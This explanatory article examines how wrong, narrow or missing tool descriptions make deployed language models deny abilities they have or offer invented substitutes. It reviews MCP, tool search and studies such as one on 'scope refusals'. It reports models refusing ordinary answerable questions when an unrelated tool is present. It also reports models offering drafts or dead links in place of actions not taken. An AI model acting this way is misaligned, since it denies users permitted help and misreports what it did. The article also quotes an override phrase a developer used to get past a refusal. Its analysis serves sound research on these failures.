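# How wrong or incomplete tool descriptions change what a deployed language model does

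## How a model learns what it can do in a deployment

A language model takes in text and produces more text. On its own it cannot look up today's weather, send an email or save a file. Companies that build products on language models therefore give them tools, which are functions outside the model, such as web search or running code, that the surrounding software executes when the model outputs a call to them. This software, the host application, supplies the model with descriptions of the tools, runs the calls, returns the results and displays the replies to the user. A deployment is the model as one user encounters it, together with its host application, tools, permissions and system prompt (text that the product's operator places before the conversation).

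A model learns what it can do in a deployment mostly from text, which can be wrong. The model may then tell a user that it cannot do something the deployment allows, which is a false denial. Or it may offer an invented substitute, which is a made-up link, file, result or promise in place of an action that never happened. Both errors can occur even when the code works and the model is capable.

### One tool call from start to finish

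Anthropic's Claude documentation page *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations and the format of their inputs, and the model decides when to request them. Another Anthropic page, *Tool use with Claude*, shows the full exchange for a weather lookup.

The host application first sends the provider a request containing the user's question about the weather in San Francisco and a list of tool definitions. A tool definition, or tool schema, is the information the model receives about a tool: a name (`get_weather`), a prose description ("Get the current weather for a given location") and a typed list of parameters, here one required string for the location.

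The provider then turns the definitions into prompt text. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows the template, which starts with a sentence saying that tools are available, followed by formatting instructions, the definitions, and the operator's system prompt. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a similar step and notes that definitions take up context and are billed as input tokens. OpenAI has published the exact text for gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models. Each function becomes a short piece of typed code, with its description as a comment on the line above. The return type is always `any`, so the model can know in advance what a function returns only if someone explains it in prose.

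If the model calls the weather tool, it outputs a structured request with the tool's name and the argument "San Francisco, CA", then stops generating. The host application runs the lookup and sends the model a second request containing the original messages, the model's call and the result, "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy". The model can then call another tool or write its answer. Anthropic's servers, rather than the host application, run a few tools, such as web search, but the model still works from a definition and a result.

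Finally, the interface displays the reply. In the gpt-oss format, the model labels its messages by channel, and the host application must show the user the "final" channel and hide the model's reasoning. The documented cycle ends when the model stops calling tools, and it includes no report to the model on what the interface displayed. If a link opened or a button appeared, the model can get this information only from the user's next message, unless someone described the interface to it beforehand.

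### Tools from third parties: the Model Context Protocol

In the simplest case, one developer writes the function, its definition and the interface, but often different people write them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard by which servers offer tools, with their descriptions, to model applications. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. Model Context Protocol (2026), which announced the current version, reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the protocol's main software kits. The standard is plainly in wide use, although the number of downloads is not the number of users.

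A server here is a program, such as one that provides access to a company's database. The host application sends it a `tools/list` request and gets tool definitions back. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes how the host application merges the lists from all its servers into a single registry for the model. When the model picks a tool, the host application sends the server a `tools/call` request and passes the result to the model. This is the same cycle as before, except that the tool definition now comes from someone the application's developer may not know.

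Some details of the specification affect whether that definition is true for a given user. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows the list to vary with the caller's authorization, so two people using the same product may have different tools. A server can also state how long a client may keep a copy of the list (five minutes in the example), and a tool removed during that time may still be in the model's prompt. A tool may also return a link to a resource, with an address such as `file:///project/src/main.rs`, for the client to fetch. Whether a person can open that address depends on the host application, and the protocol does not specify how applications manage what they receive. Whoever writes a server's tool description cannot know how every host application will display the output.

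### What stays hidden from the model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, a study of MCP tool descriptions, put the model's position formally. Each tool is a tuple

$$t_i = \langle name_i, desc_i, schema_i, impl_i \rangle$$

where $impl_i$ is the implementation, the code that actually runs. The model has access only to the first three parts, $\mathcal{M}_i = \langle name_i, desc_i, schema_i \rangle$. Given a user's query $q$, it selects

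$$\hat{t} = \underset{t_i}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; P(t_i \mid q, \mathcal{M}_i; \theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. It may also select $\bot$, no tool at all.

The second expression does not include the tool's implementation. Anthropic makes the same point about Claude, which receives the schema and the result but never the code. Before the first call, the model has only the description as evidence of what the tool does. The first result adds one sample of the tool's behavior, which can contradict the description.

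### Other sources of belief

"Belief" here means whatever the model's replies treat as true about its own abilities. Sources of belief include tool definitions and statements about abilities that operators write into the system prompt. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, compared two of the prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude chat product and found a new rule that requires the model to search for available tools whose definitions it has not yet loaded before concluding that it lacks a capability. Under this rule, "I don't have access to X" is correct only after that search has found nothing.

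The published prompts leave out the tool descriptions, which Willison considers arguably the more important documentation. He obtained them by asking the model to copy out its tools, and it listed 23. The list is good evidence of which tools the model treats as available, but weaker evidence of which tools the host application really offers.

The model also gets information about what it can do from earlier turns of the conversation, which the host application sends again with each request. If the model mistakenly says "I can't create files" in its second reply, that statement is still in the prompt for its tenth. For the gpt-oss format, OpenAI advises developers to drop the model's reasoning from the history once it has given a final answer, except for reasoning that leads to tool calls. The prompt may therefore include the mistaken statement without the reasoning behind it.

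A model also learns what it can do from error messages, and the host application controls which ones reach it. Model Context Protocol separates protocol errors, such as a call to an unknown tool, from execution errors, such as a departure date in the past. Clients should pass execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself, and may pass on protocol errors. Anthropic provides a flag that developers can use to mark a result as an error, but what the model concludes about its abilities depends on the wording that comes with the flag. Habits from training also affect how the model interprets all of this information. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on the exact definitions of some common tools.

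The texts that tell a model what it can do can disagree. When instructions conflict, gpt-oss follows a fixed order of priority: the system message, the developer's message (which contains the operator's system prompt), the user's messages, the model's own earlier messages, and tool output. This order helps little when the conflict is about a fact, because an outdated line in the operator's prompt ranks above a new tool result that disproves it.

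### Why a description works as configuration

In ordinary software, configuration is whatever changes a program's behaviour without a change to its code. A tool description fits that definition. If the query and the weights in the selection formula above are fixed, only the text $\mathcal{M}_i$ can vary, so editing a sentence in it can change what the model does next without changing the code or the weights.

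Experiments support this for the choice between tools. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that simple edits to a description can substantially shift which of several suitable tools a model picks. Assertive phrasing, a usage example, and a claim that the tool is actively maintained each had this effect. The paper traces the problem to protocols under which a description is "entirely decoupled" from what the tool does. It does not measure how often a bad description makes a model tell a user it lacks an ability, which is a different behaviour from preferring one tool over another.

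Anthropic also advises developers to control tool use through text. Its guide explains that Claude calls a tool when the request matches the tool's "described capability" and the answer is not already in the conversation. Adding "Use the tools to investigate before responding" to the system prompt makes Claude call tools more often, and an instruction to always call a tool first increases calls further. The guide gives no figures for either effect.

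Because a model relies on a tool's description to learn what the tool can do, a developer who adds a feature without updating the description does not change when the model calls the tool. The model will not use the feature until a result reveals it or a user insists on it.

Errors in a tool description are also more likely to go uncaught than errors in most configuration. Ordinary settings pass through a parser that rejects invalid values, and parts of a tool definition are checked in a similar way. OpenAI's strict mode makes the model's arguments match the declared schema, and Anthropic's interface returns an error if a developer supplies an example input that violates the schema. Neither check covers the description, so a false sentence goes straight into the prompt. A description also only makes a behavior more or less likely, whereas a setting such as `tool_choice: none` prevents Claude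 from calling tools at all.

### Text against deployment

Wang and colleagues derive two failures from their formula. In a missed invocation, the model selects no tool even though the right one exists, because its description is not specific enough. In an erroneous selection, the model picks the wrong tool because another tool's description is too general or ambiguous. Both failures assume that a right tool exists, so they don't cover a model that promises something no tool can do. The tuple also describes only the tool, while a user's experience depends on the interface as well. For a deployment, it is more useful to take one capability at a time and compare what a reader of the text would conclude about it with what the whole system does.

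| | The deployment can do it | The deployment cannot do it |
|---|---|---|
| **A reader of the text concludes that it can** | Correct yes | Overstated capability: risk of an invented substitute or a failed call |
| **A reader of the text concludes that it cannot** | Understated capability: risk of a false denial | Correct no |

A text can understate a capability by denying it, omitting it, or describing it too narrowly. Omission is the least clear, because the reader has to guess whether the capability exists. The table also holds only for a particular user at a particular moment. If a server offers different tools depending on authorization, a line in the system prompt that claims a capability can be correct for one account and an overstatement for another.

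Some mismatches are deliberate. OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting lets a developer restrict the model to a subset of its tools for one request while still sending the full list, which saves money through prompt caching. Most mismatches are presumably accidental. Wang and colleagues surveyed 10,831 MCP servers and found that descriptions often misstate or omit important information about a tool.

### A constructed example: run_python

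Suppose an assistant has one tool, `run_python`, which runs Python code in a sandbox isolated from the user's machine. When the code saves a file to `/outputs`, the interface puts a download button for that file under the reply. The interface does not open links to file paths, so clicking one does nothing. A user pastes in a list of expenses and asks for a spreadsheet to download, which this deployment can provide.

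Here are three definitions of the tool. Only the description differs.

```
name: run_python
description: Runs Python code and returns whatever it prints.
  Files saved to /outputs appear to the user as download
  buttons under the reply. No link is needed.
parameters: code (string, required)
```

```
name: run_python
description: Runs Python code. For calculations only.
parameters: code (string, required)
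```

```
name: run_python
description: Runs Python code and returns whatever it prints.
  To give the user a file, save it to /outputs and write a
  link in the reply: file:///outputs/<filename>
parameters: code (string, required)
```

OpenAI suggests an "intern test" for function definitions: could a person use the function correctly given only what the model received? An intern given the first definition would know that she can make the spreadsheet, where to save it and how the user will get it. She would run the code and tell the user that the file is below.

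The second definition understates what the model can do. "For calculations only" could mean that the sandbox cannot write files, that the operator does not want files, or just that the tool is good at calculations. On either of the first two readings, the model tells the user that it cannot make a spreadsheet, which is false. On the third, it might try to make one, but it would still have no information about the button.

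An intern given the third definition correctly believes that she can deliver a file, but wrongly believes that the user will get it by clicking her link. The definition therefore belongs in two cells of the table, as a correct yes for the file and an overstatement for the link. The button still appears because the code saved the file to the right folder. A user who notices the button can get the spreadsheet, but one who trusts the reply clicks the dead link and may well decide that the file never existed. The intern followed the definition exactly, so a model that follows instructions more faithfully would make this error more consistently.

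OpenAI's published description of the Python tool that gpt-oss models used in training closely resembles the second definition. It presents the tool as one for internal reasoning and rules out code meant for the user to see, such as code that produces plots, tables or files. Three sentences later, it offers a drive, `/mnt/data`, for saving "user files", and it lists internet access as "UNKNOWN". This leaves unclear whether a user can receive a file. OpenAI recommends the published format for reliability, so a developer who builds download buttons for these models starts with a description that steers the model away from using them.

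## When a narrow tool is read as a limit on what the model may answer

In the constructed example, the words "For calculations only" encouraged the model to deny an ability it had. A model can also do this when the tool definition is accurate and contains no such words. With one narrow tool in its prompt, it may respond to an unrelated question by claiming that it can do only what the tool does.

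*Need help understanding function calling mixed with prompts answered without functions*, a post by William_Blackburn on Google's developer forum, describes a program built on Gemini 2.0 Flash with a single tool. The tool's whole description was "Calculates the monthly salary of an employee". When the developer asked for a paragraph about San Francisco, the model replied that it could "only calculate the monthly salary of an employee", although the word "only" was not in the description. The model also refused to define "entangle", but gave the definition after the developer typed "Ignore declared tools and answer anyway".

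In an older thread, *Google Gemini not provides response if tools are given*, Gemini 1.0 Pro named the US president, but refused the same question after the developer added a function that multiplies two numbers. *Functions and their usage* reports that the same request sometimes triggered a function call and sometimes didn't. These are undated user reports, all about Gemini models, and they don't show how common the failure is.

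### The same question with and without a tool

In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) measured whether models treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may answer. They wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten subject areas and gave each area one tool. The weather tool, for example, looks up current conditions. One question in each pair needs the tool ("What is the current weather in Paris?"), and the other tests general knowledge on the same subject ("Which atmospheric layer contains most weather?"). They wrote each general question to have a single checkable answer, be answerable from memory, and fall outside the tool's function.

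Six models answered each general question under three conditions: without the tool, with the tool available, and with the tool available after an earlier exchange in which the model had used it. They also answered the questions that need the tool, to check that they still used it when they should. They received no instruction to use or avoid it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the six models, judged whether each reply contained the correct answer.

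| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, unneeded tool | Correct, unneeded tool after an earlier call | Trials with a call to the unneeded tool (no earlier call) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 39.0% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 56.0% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 63.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 94.4% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 16.0% |
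| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 65.2% | 76.0% |

Across all six models, correct answers fell from an average of 98.2% without a tool to 63.5% with one they didn't need. Two models barely changed, while the other four lost between a third and three quarters of their correct answers. Lack of knowledge can't explain the drop, because the models answered nearly all of the same questions correctly without a tool.

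### Failures without a call

The answer to one weather question is "anemometer", the instrument that measures wind speed. Flash-Lite gave that answer when it had no tool, but with the weather lookup available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Flash-Lite was right not to call the tool, since a lookup of current conditions can't return the name of an instrument, but it should have answered from memory.

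Paturi and colleagues report calls and correct answers separately, but a little algebra shows how far calls could explain the losses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, write a model's accuracy when it has tools as

$$acc = a^0 + c\,(a^1 - a^0)$$

where $c$ is the share of trials with at least one call, $a^1$ is accuracy in those trials, and $a^0$ is accuracy in the rest. For Flash-Lite, $acc = 0.234$ and $c = 0.078$. Since $a^1$ must lie between 0 and 1, $a^0$ must lie between about 17% and 25%. So even when Flash-Lite left the tool alone, it failed about three times in four or more.

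The same calculation gives 50–74% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54–89% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both ranges are well below the scores without a tool, so all three Gemini models lost answers in trials where they made no call. For Pro, though, calls could account for up to 26 of the 34 points lost, so the paper's claim that calls don't explain the drop is much better supported for Flash-Lite.

### Llama's failure looks different

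Llama 3.3 70B called the unneeded tool in 76.0% of trials, and by the same formula it was right in at most half of them. On the questions that need the tool, it made a call in every trial but got only 35.0% right. The tool fits those questions, so misreading its scope can't explain the result, and something seems to go wrong after the call.

The judge received only the question and the final reply, so it had little way to check a live value such as today's weather. This makes the 35.0% less certain, although the same judge passed Grok 4.1 Fast on 86.0% of these questions.

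When a model calls a tool that can't help, the cause is often the tool's parameter list, according to *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In one case, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store. The only available tool checks Nintendo Switch games, but its two parameters, game title and region, match the details in the question.

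Liu and colleagues built 5,050 cases like this and tested five open models. With randomly paired tools, the models made calls in at most 0.16% of cases. When the details in the question fitted the tool's parameters, the rate rose to as much as 41.9%, and to 90.4% with four more matching parameters. The question "What is the capital of Australia?" could fit a place lookup in the same way. The tests excluded original Llama models because Llama models did not consistently follow the tool-call format.

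An unhelpful tool result may then cause further errors. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes models that remember the correct answer but replace it with "insufficient information" when a tool returns nothing. This could explain some of Llama's failures on general questions, but not those where the tool returned the information Llama needed. Grok 4.1 Fast made a needless call in 16.0% of trials and still answered every question correctly, so a needless call is not harmful in itself.

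### What an earlier tool call changes

The salary program's developer noticed that the refusals came mostly at the start of a chat and stopped after one successful tool call. Paturi and colleagues tested for this by following each question across the three settings. Of the 2,945 answers that were correct without a tool, 1,056 became wrong when the tool was available. After an earlier tool call, 410 of these were correct again and 646 were still wrong, while 232 answers that had stayed correct when the tool was available became wrong.

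The developer's experience best matches the results for Llama and Flash-Lite. With an earlier call, Llama recovered 165 answers and lost 31, and Flash-Lite recovered 99 and lost 21. But Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered 64 and lost 81, and Pro recovered 74 and lost 86. The paper concludes that an earlier call loosens the constraint for the most suppressed models and tightens it for the least suppressed.

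The second half of that conclusion is weak. Each model answered each question once per setting, and a model that answers a question correctly half the time will often give different results on two runs under identical conditions. McNemar's test, which compares the number of changes in each direction, gives p-values of about 0.16 for Flash and 0.34 for Pro on the published counts, so chance could easily produce differences of that size. Llama's gain of 27 points is far too large to be explained by chance.

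### Is the tool's scope taken as a boundary?

Paturi and colleagues suggest that models treat the tool's function as a limit on what they may answer, when the tool is an optional extra. The anemometer reply and the forum reports fit this explanation well, since in each case the model cites the tool's function as the reason for refusing.

Accuracy also differed between subjects. When the available tool computed definite integrals, a closely related task, the median model answered only 37.0% of the indefinite integration questions correctly. The paper argues that answers suffer most where the tool's function is closest to the question. But measurement had the highest median, at 91.0%, even though a unit converter is just as close to "How many metres are in one kilometre?" A converter can in fact answer that question, so some of the measurement questions may not fall outside the tool's function.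 With one tool per subject, the experiment can't separate the effect of closeness from other differences between subjects.

The judge also marked replies only as correct or incorrect and did not count refusals, so the statement that Flash-Lite "declines to answer" about three questions in four is an inference. It is a good inference, because a model that scored 99.4% without a tool is unlikely to have started making that many factual errors.

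*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by the same six authors, did sort replies by type. It gave the judge the tool's declared capability, because a refusal that cites a tool's limits can be true or false, and a judge without the declaration can only guess which. Applying the same method to the 1,056 lost answers would show how many were scope refusals.

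### The scope instruction and its costs

Paturi and colleagues then repeated the whole experiment with a four-sentence instruction added to the system prompt. They told the model that tools are optional and give access to a narrow set of external information, and that having them doesn't limit its general knowledge or the kinds of questions it may answer. They told it to use a tool only when a question specifically requires the information that tool provides. If the tool doesn't suit the question, the model should answer from its own knowledge "rather than refusing or forcing the question into the tool's schema".

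| Model | Correct, unneeded tool | Correct, needed tool | Called the needed tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.4% → 64.4% | 78.8% → 95.8% | 85.8% → 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.4% → 93.8% | 98.6% → 94.0% | 99.2% → 97.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6% → 93.4% | 95.4% → 86.8% | 98.2% → 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.6% → 95.2% | 84.6% → 79.8% | 94.4% → 72.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100.0% → 97.6% | 86.0% → 85.4% | 99.6% → 89.8% |
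| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0% → 83.6% | 35.0% → 87.2% | 100.0% → 99.6% |

On the general questions, the average of the six models rose from 63.5% to 88.0%, with Llama gaining 45.6 points and Flash-Lite 41.0. Flash-Lite still failed on more than a third of the questions it could answer without a tool.

The instruction most clearly hurt GPT-OSS 20B, which had almost nothing to gain from it. The model's use of the tool when it was needed fell by 22 points, and Grok's fell by about 10. The paper describes a trade-off in which scope refusals decrease but missed calls increase.

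That account doesn't fit every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8.6 points on questions that need the tool while calling it as often as before, so missed calls can't explain the drop. Llama and Flash-Lite improved on both kinds of question.

The paper attributes the refusals to a probable misunderstanding about scope, because a clarification about scope restored the answers. The recovery is some evidence for this, but the instruction's last sentence also tells the model to answer and not refuse, which could raise the score whatever the cause of the refusals. The full instruction also raised Llama's score by 52 points on questions where the tool was the right one to use. The experiment tested the four sentences only together, so its results can't show which of them raised the scores.

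### Whether models recognise when they need a tool

Research suggests that these models can tell which questions need a tool. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 2,250 test tasks, from trivial sums to questions about invented facts that no model could have memorised. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether a model would fail without a tool, using the model's internal activations just before it started to write. The probe scored 0.89–0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

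The models followed this signal poorly. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. When Sun and colleagues told the models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly, they made fewer calls on both easy and hard tasks. Averaged over the six models, accuracy fell by 6.3 points on easy tasks and 11.1 on hard ones, even though the models cut fewer calls on the hard tasks. The scope instruction similarly reduced calls that GPT-OSS needed. Llama 3.3 70B was again an exception, and its accuracy rose slightly on easy and medium tasks when it made fewer calls.

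*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as needing a tool for a question if that model fails at least once in ten attempts without one. Four small open models wrongly called or skipped the tool on 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic questions and 30.8–41.8% of factual ones. In most of these errors, a probe (a classifier applied to the model's internal states) correctly identified whether the model needed the tool, but the model did the opposite. When the probe decided whether to call the tool, Qwen3-8B's error rate on arithmetic questions fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. "Knowing" in the title means that a probe can extract the information, which doesn't imply that the model uses it.

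Both studies treat the model's choice as one between calling the tool and answering directly. Scope refusal is a third outcome, in which the model correctly doesn't call the tool but then gives no answer. This gets full marks on common tests for irrelevant tools. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026), for example, used a standard benchmark in which a model passes if it explains that the tool is irrelevant. Flash-Lite, which called the unneeded tool in only 7.8% of trials, would score very well on such a test.

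### Different wording and newer models

Paturi and colleagues varied whether a tool was present but not how it was described, so their results are only indirect evidence about descriptions that understate what a tool does, such as "For calculations only".

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave three small open models questions about molecules, a tool that could answer them, and one of three descriptions of that tool. Phi-4 called the tool in 50% of trials with one description, 64% with another and 94% with the third. The wording of the question could matter even more. Qwen2.5-72B called its tools in at most 3% of trials when the question asked for the answer alone, and in at least 61% under the other wordings. An operator who adds "reply with the answer only" to get neat output could unknowingly stop the model from calling a tool.

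When Liu and colleagues replaced one matching parameter in an irrelevant tool's definition with an unrelated one, Qwen3-8B's calls to that tool fell by 58%. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* found that GPT-4.1 used tools with longer descriptions more often, but Qwen2.5-7B did not. All of these experiments counted tool calls, not how often a model tells a user that it can't help. Since some models infer a limit from an accurate definition, a definition that states one will probably make them refuse more often, though how much more has not been measured.

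Evidence on newer models is also limited. Zeng and colleagues tested several models released in late 2025 on school-level maths problems that each model could usually solve unaided. When tools were available, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 98.0% to 86.5%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 71.0% to 72.8%. The accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller and older model, fell from 88.6% to 39.4%.

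These figures probably overstate the harm a little. The researchers chose the easy problems by each model's success without tools, so the set includes some lucky successes, and a second run would score lower even without tools. That effect can hardly explain Gemini 3 Pro's drop of more than 11 points. But a maths tool is at least relevant to a maths problem, and Zeng and colleagues did not count refusals, so it is an open question whether current models still read a narrow tool as a limit on what they may answer.

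### A fault of the model or of the configuration

The argument for blaming the model rather than the tool description is that the text alone can't explain the failure. All six models received the same definitions and questions, but Grok answered every question and Flash-Lite answered less than a quarter. Size and general ability don't explain it either, since GPT-OSS 20B lost almost nothing and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a third of its answers. Presumably something in training makes the difference, but the study wasn't designed to find out what. The salary tool's description was also true, and its author had no obvious reason to add that the model could still define words.

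The configuration can be faulted for leaving out whether the model should answer general questions. A tool list is some evidence of what a product is for, and some operators do want a payroll assistant that declines to discuss San Francisco, so the model has to guess, much as it does when a description omits a capability. The operator can remove most of this guesswork now by adding a few sentences to the prompt.

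The first view is more convincing about the cause. A prompt that works for one model and severely impairs another points to a difference between the models, and a developer shouldn't have to state that a model with a calculator can still use its other knowledge. The second view is more useful to an operator, who can change the prompt but not the weights. But it doesn't justify adding the scope instruction for every model. With the instruction, Flash-Lite and Llama did better on both general questions and those that need the tool. GPT-OSS 20B gained 0.6 points on general questions but lost 4.8 on those that need the tool, so an operator using that model would do better to leave the instruction out.

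## When an available capability is missing from the model's context

Scope refusals occur when a tool is in the prompt and the model infers too much from it. A model can also deny having an ability because the right tool is missing from its prompt, even though the host application could run that tool.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to add a dentist's appointment to her calendar. The deployment has a calendar tool, but the host application has left its definition out of the prompt. The model can compare the request only with the definitions it has, and none of them fits. If $V$ is the set of tools whose definitions are in the prompt, the selection formula from the first section becomes a choice from a shorter list:

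$$\hat{t} \in V \cup \{\bot\}$$

The calendar tool is not in $V$, the list of tools in the model's context, so the model can't select it, however good its description is. The model selects no tool ($\bot$) but still has to write a reply. The reply "I don't have access to your calendar" fairly summarizes the tools it was shown.

A model can soundly infer that it lacks any capability missing from its tool list if the list is complete. Database designers call this the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever the records don't contain as false. Benchmarks that withhold a function reward the model for saying it can't do the task, because in that setting it can't. The same reply is false when the application has a suitable tool but holds back its definition. Such an omission leaves no trace in the prompt, unlike an explicit notice that a tool is disabled.

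A model that isn't told about an available tool can also fail without saying it lacks the capability, so searching transcripts for "I can't" will miss these failures. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), from the Indonesian edition of the company's public archive of system prompts, covers two examples. The model may ask the user for something a tool could look up, such as her location. Or, when a user says "Add this to my Todoist," it may write a draft instead of adding the item to her list.

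### Why applications hold definitions back

A deferred tool is an available tool whose definition enters the prompt only after the model searches for it. Developers defer tools mainly because definitions are long. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a setup with five MCP servers whose 58 tool definitions take about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. GitHub's 35 tools take about 26,000 of those tokens and Slack's 11 take about 21,000, so a few long definitions can use nearly as many tokens as a larger number of short ones. In Anthropic's own work, definitions have reached 134,000 tokens.

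Claude also gets worse at picking the right tool when it is given more than 30 to 50 tools, according to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*. Similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`, are a particular problem.

With deferral, the prompt starts with a search tool of about 500 tokens, and the model loads other tools as it needs them. In Anthropic's example with more than 50 MCP tools, deferral cuts the tokens used before any work begins from about 77,000 to about 8,700, which includes three to five tools found by searching. Anthropic reports an 85% reduction, though those totals work out to 89%.

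### How a deferred tool reaches the model

The developer still sends every definition to Anthropic with each request, but marks some of them `defer_loading: true`. Anthropic's servers keep the marked definitions out of the prompt. The model starts with the search tool and any tools the developer didn't defer. Anthropic recommends loading the three to five most used tools from the start.

When a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model calls the search tool with the pattern `weather`. The server compares the pattern with the name, description, parameter names and parameter descriptions of each tool in the catalog. It returns references to the matching tools, up to five unless the model requests more. The server then expands each reference into a full definition at that point in the conversation. The model now has `get_weather` in its context and calls it like any other tool.

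References to the tools a model has found stay in the conversation history, and the server expands them again on each request, so the model can use those tools later without another search. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents keeps a discovered tool available until the software compacts (condenses to save space) the messages in which the model found it. In a long session, the model may therefore have to search again for a tool it used successfully an hour earlier.

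A search that matches nothing returns an empty list. A search that fails to run, because of a malformed pattern or a timeout, returns an error code. Neither result establishes that the deployment lacks the capability, since a failed search did not check the definitions and an empty list shows only that no definition matched the words used.

### Why a search misses

Developers can choose between two built-in kinds of tool search. In one, the model writes a regular expression, a pattern that the server matches character by character. In the other, the model writes an ordinary phrase, and the server ranks tools with BM25, a standard formula that scores texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Because both depend on wording, either can miss a tool whose description uses a synonym of the search term.

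Anthropic offers a good and a bad definition of a tool for looking up orders. The good one has the name `search_customer_orders` and a description that mentions date range, status, total amount, items, shipping and payment. The bad one has the name `query_db_orders` and the description "Execute order query". Here is how four simple patterns would fare against the names and descriptions alone:

| Search pattern | `search_customer_orders` | `query_db_orders` |
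|---|---|---|
| `order` | found | found |
| `customer` | found | missed |
| `shipping` | found | missed |
| `purchase` | missed | missed |

Only someone who already thinks of the data as orders can find the poor definition. But if a user asks about Jane's purchases and the model searches for "purchases", it won't find the good definition either. A second search with a different word would succeed, if the model doesn't stop when the first returns nothing.

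A query can also be too broad. In a catalog where dozens of tools mention messages, the pattern `message` may match so many that the right one isn't among the first five results. The model can raise the limit, but it first has to recognize that the results may be incomplete. Developers who want to match by meaning can build their own search with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together.

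The model first needs a reason to search. Anthropic's agent toolkit gives it a summary of the available tools. A developer who calls the model directly has to supply that hint, for instance by adding a line to the system prompt saying that the model can search for Slack, GitHub and Jira tools. This line uses a few tokens and indicates that the model's tool list is incomplete.

### How often a search finds the right tool

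A model uses a deferred tool only if three things go right. Let $s$ be the probability that it searches, $r$ the probability that the right tool is then among the results, and $u$ the probability that it goes on to choose and call that tool. Then

$$P(\text{tool used}) = s \cdot r \cdot u$$

Loading every tool definition makes the first two factors irrelevant, but it also crowds the prompt, which makes the model less likely to choose the right tool. Deferring definitions helps only if crowding would cause more failures than those two factors do.

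Deferral improved scores in Anthropic's internal tests. On evaluations with large MCP tool libraries, Claude Opus 4 rose from 49% to 74% with tool search and Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 79.5% to 88.1%, which cut their errors by about half and about 40% respectively. Anthropic was testing its own feature, and it did not publish the number of tasks or the size of the libraries. The scores also cover the whole process, so the 11.9% of cases that Opus 4.5 still failed could be due to missed searches, wrong choices or something unrelated to tools.

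Arcade.dev tested retrieval alone, the factor $r$. The company sells a platform for connecting models to tools, so it has an interest in the result. It loaded 4,027 tools into the beta version of Anthropic's feature and ran 25 everyday requests, such as posting a message to a Slack channel. A request counted as a success if the correct tool appeared in the search results, whether or not the model would have used it. The regular-expression search succeeded on 14 of the 25 requests (56%) and BM25 on 16 (64%). Missed tools included `Gmail_SendEmail`, `Slack_SendMessage` and `Zendesk_CreateTicket`.

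With only 25 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 73% for the first method and from about 45% to 80% for the second, so the test is too small to show which is better. The scoring was also strict. Arcade.dev counted one search as a miss because it returned `Youtube_SearchForVideos` instead of `Youtube_SearchVideos`. The request to email a colleague, as printed, names no email service, so more than one tool might have been suitable.

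Even with generous allowances, Arcade.dev's result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that selection accuracy "stays high even across thousands of tools". It doesn't contradict Anthropic's internal figures, which may come from much smaller tool libraries. The test is also undated, and Anthropic may have improved the search since the beta. An operator with 60 well-named tools has little reason to expect a 40% miss rate, but one with thousands of overlapping tools should measure how often the search misses.

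### The rule in the Claude Opus 4.7 prompt

Willison noticed a rule in Anthropic's prompt of 16 April 2026 that requires the model to search before saying it lacks a capability. The rule addresses the first factor, $s$, and lists things the model might wrongly believe it can't reach: the user's location, memory, calendar, files, past conversations and any external data. A companion paragraph requires the model to look for a connected integration when the user wants an action in another system, and allows it to offer a draft only if there is none.

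By 30 October Anthropic had rewritten the passage and removed the paragraph about drafts, and it kept the new wording on 9 November. The April version restricts what the model may conclude, and the October version also corrects the premise by stating that "the visible tool list is partial" and naming the kinds of tools that are deferred. This seems the better design, because a model told that its list is incomplete has a reason to search even in cases the rule's author didn't foresee. The new text also explains that a request may need two searches. To answer "did my team win last night", the model has to find out which team the user follows and then find a tool for scores.

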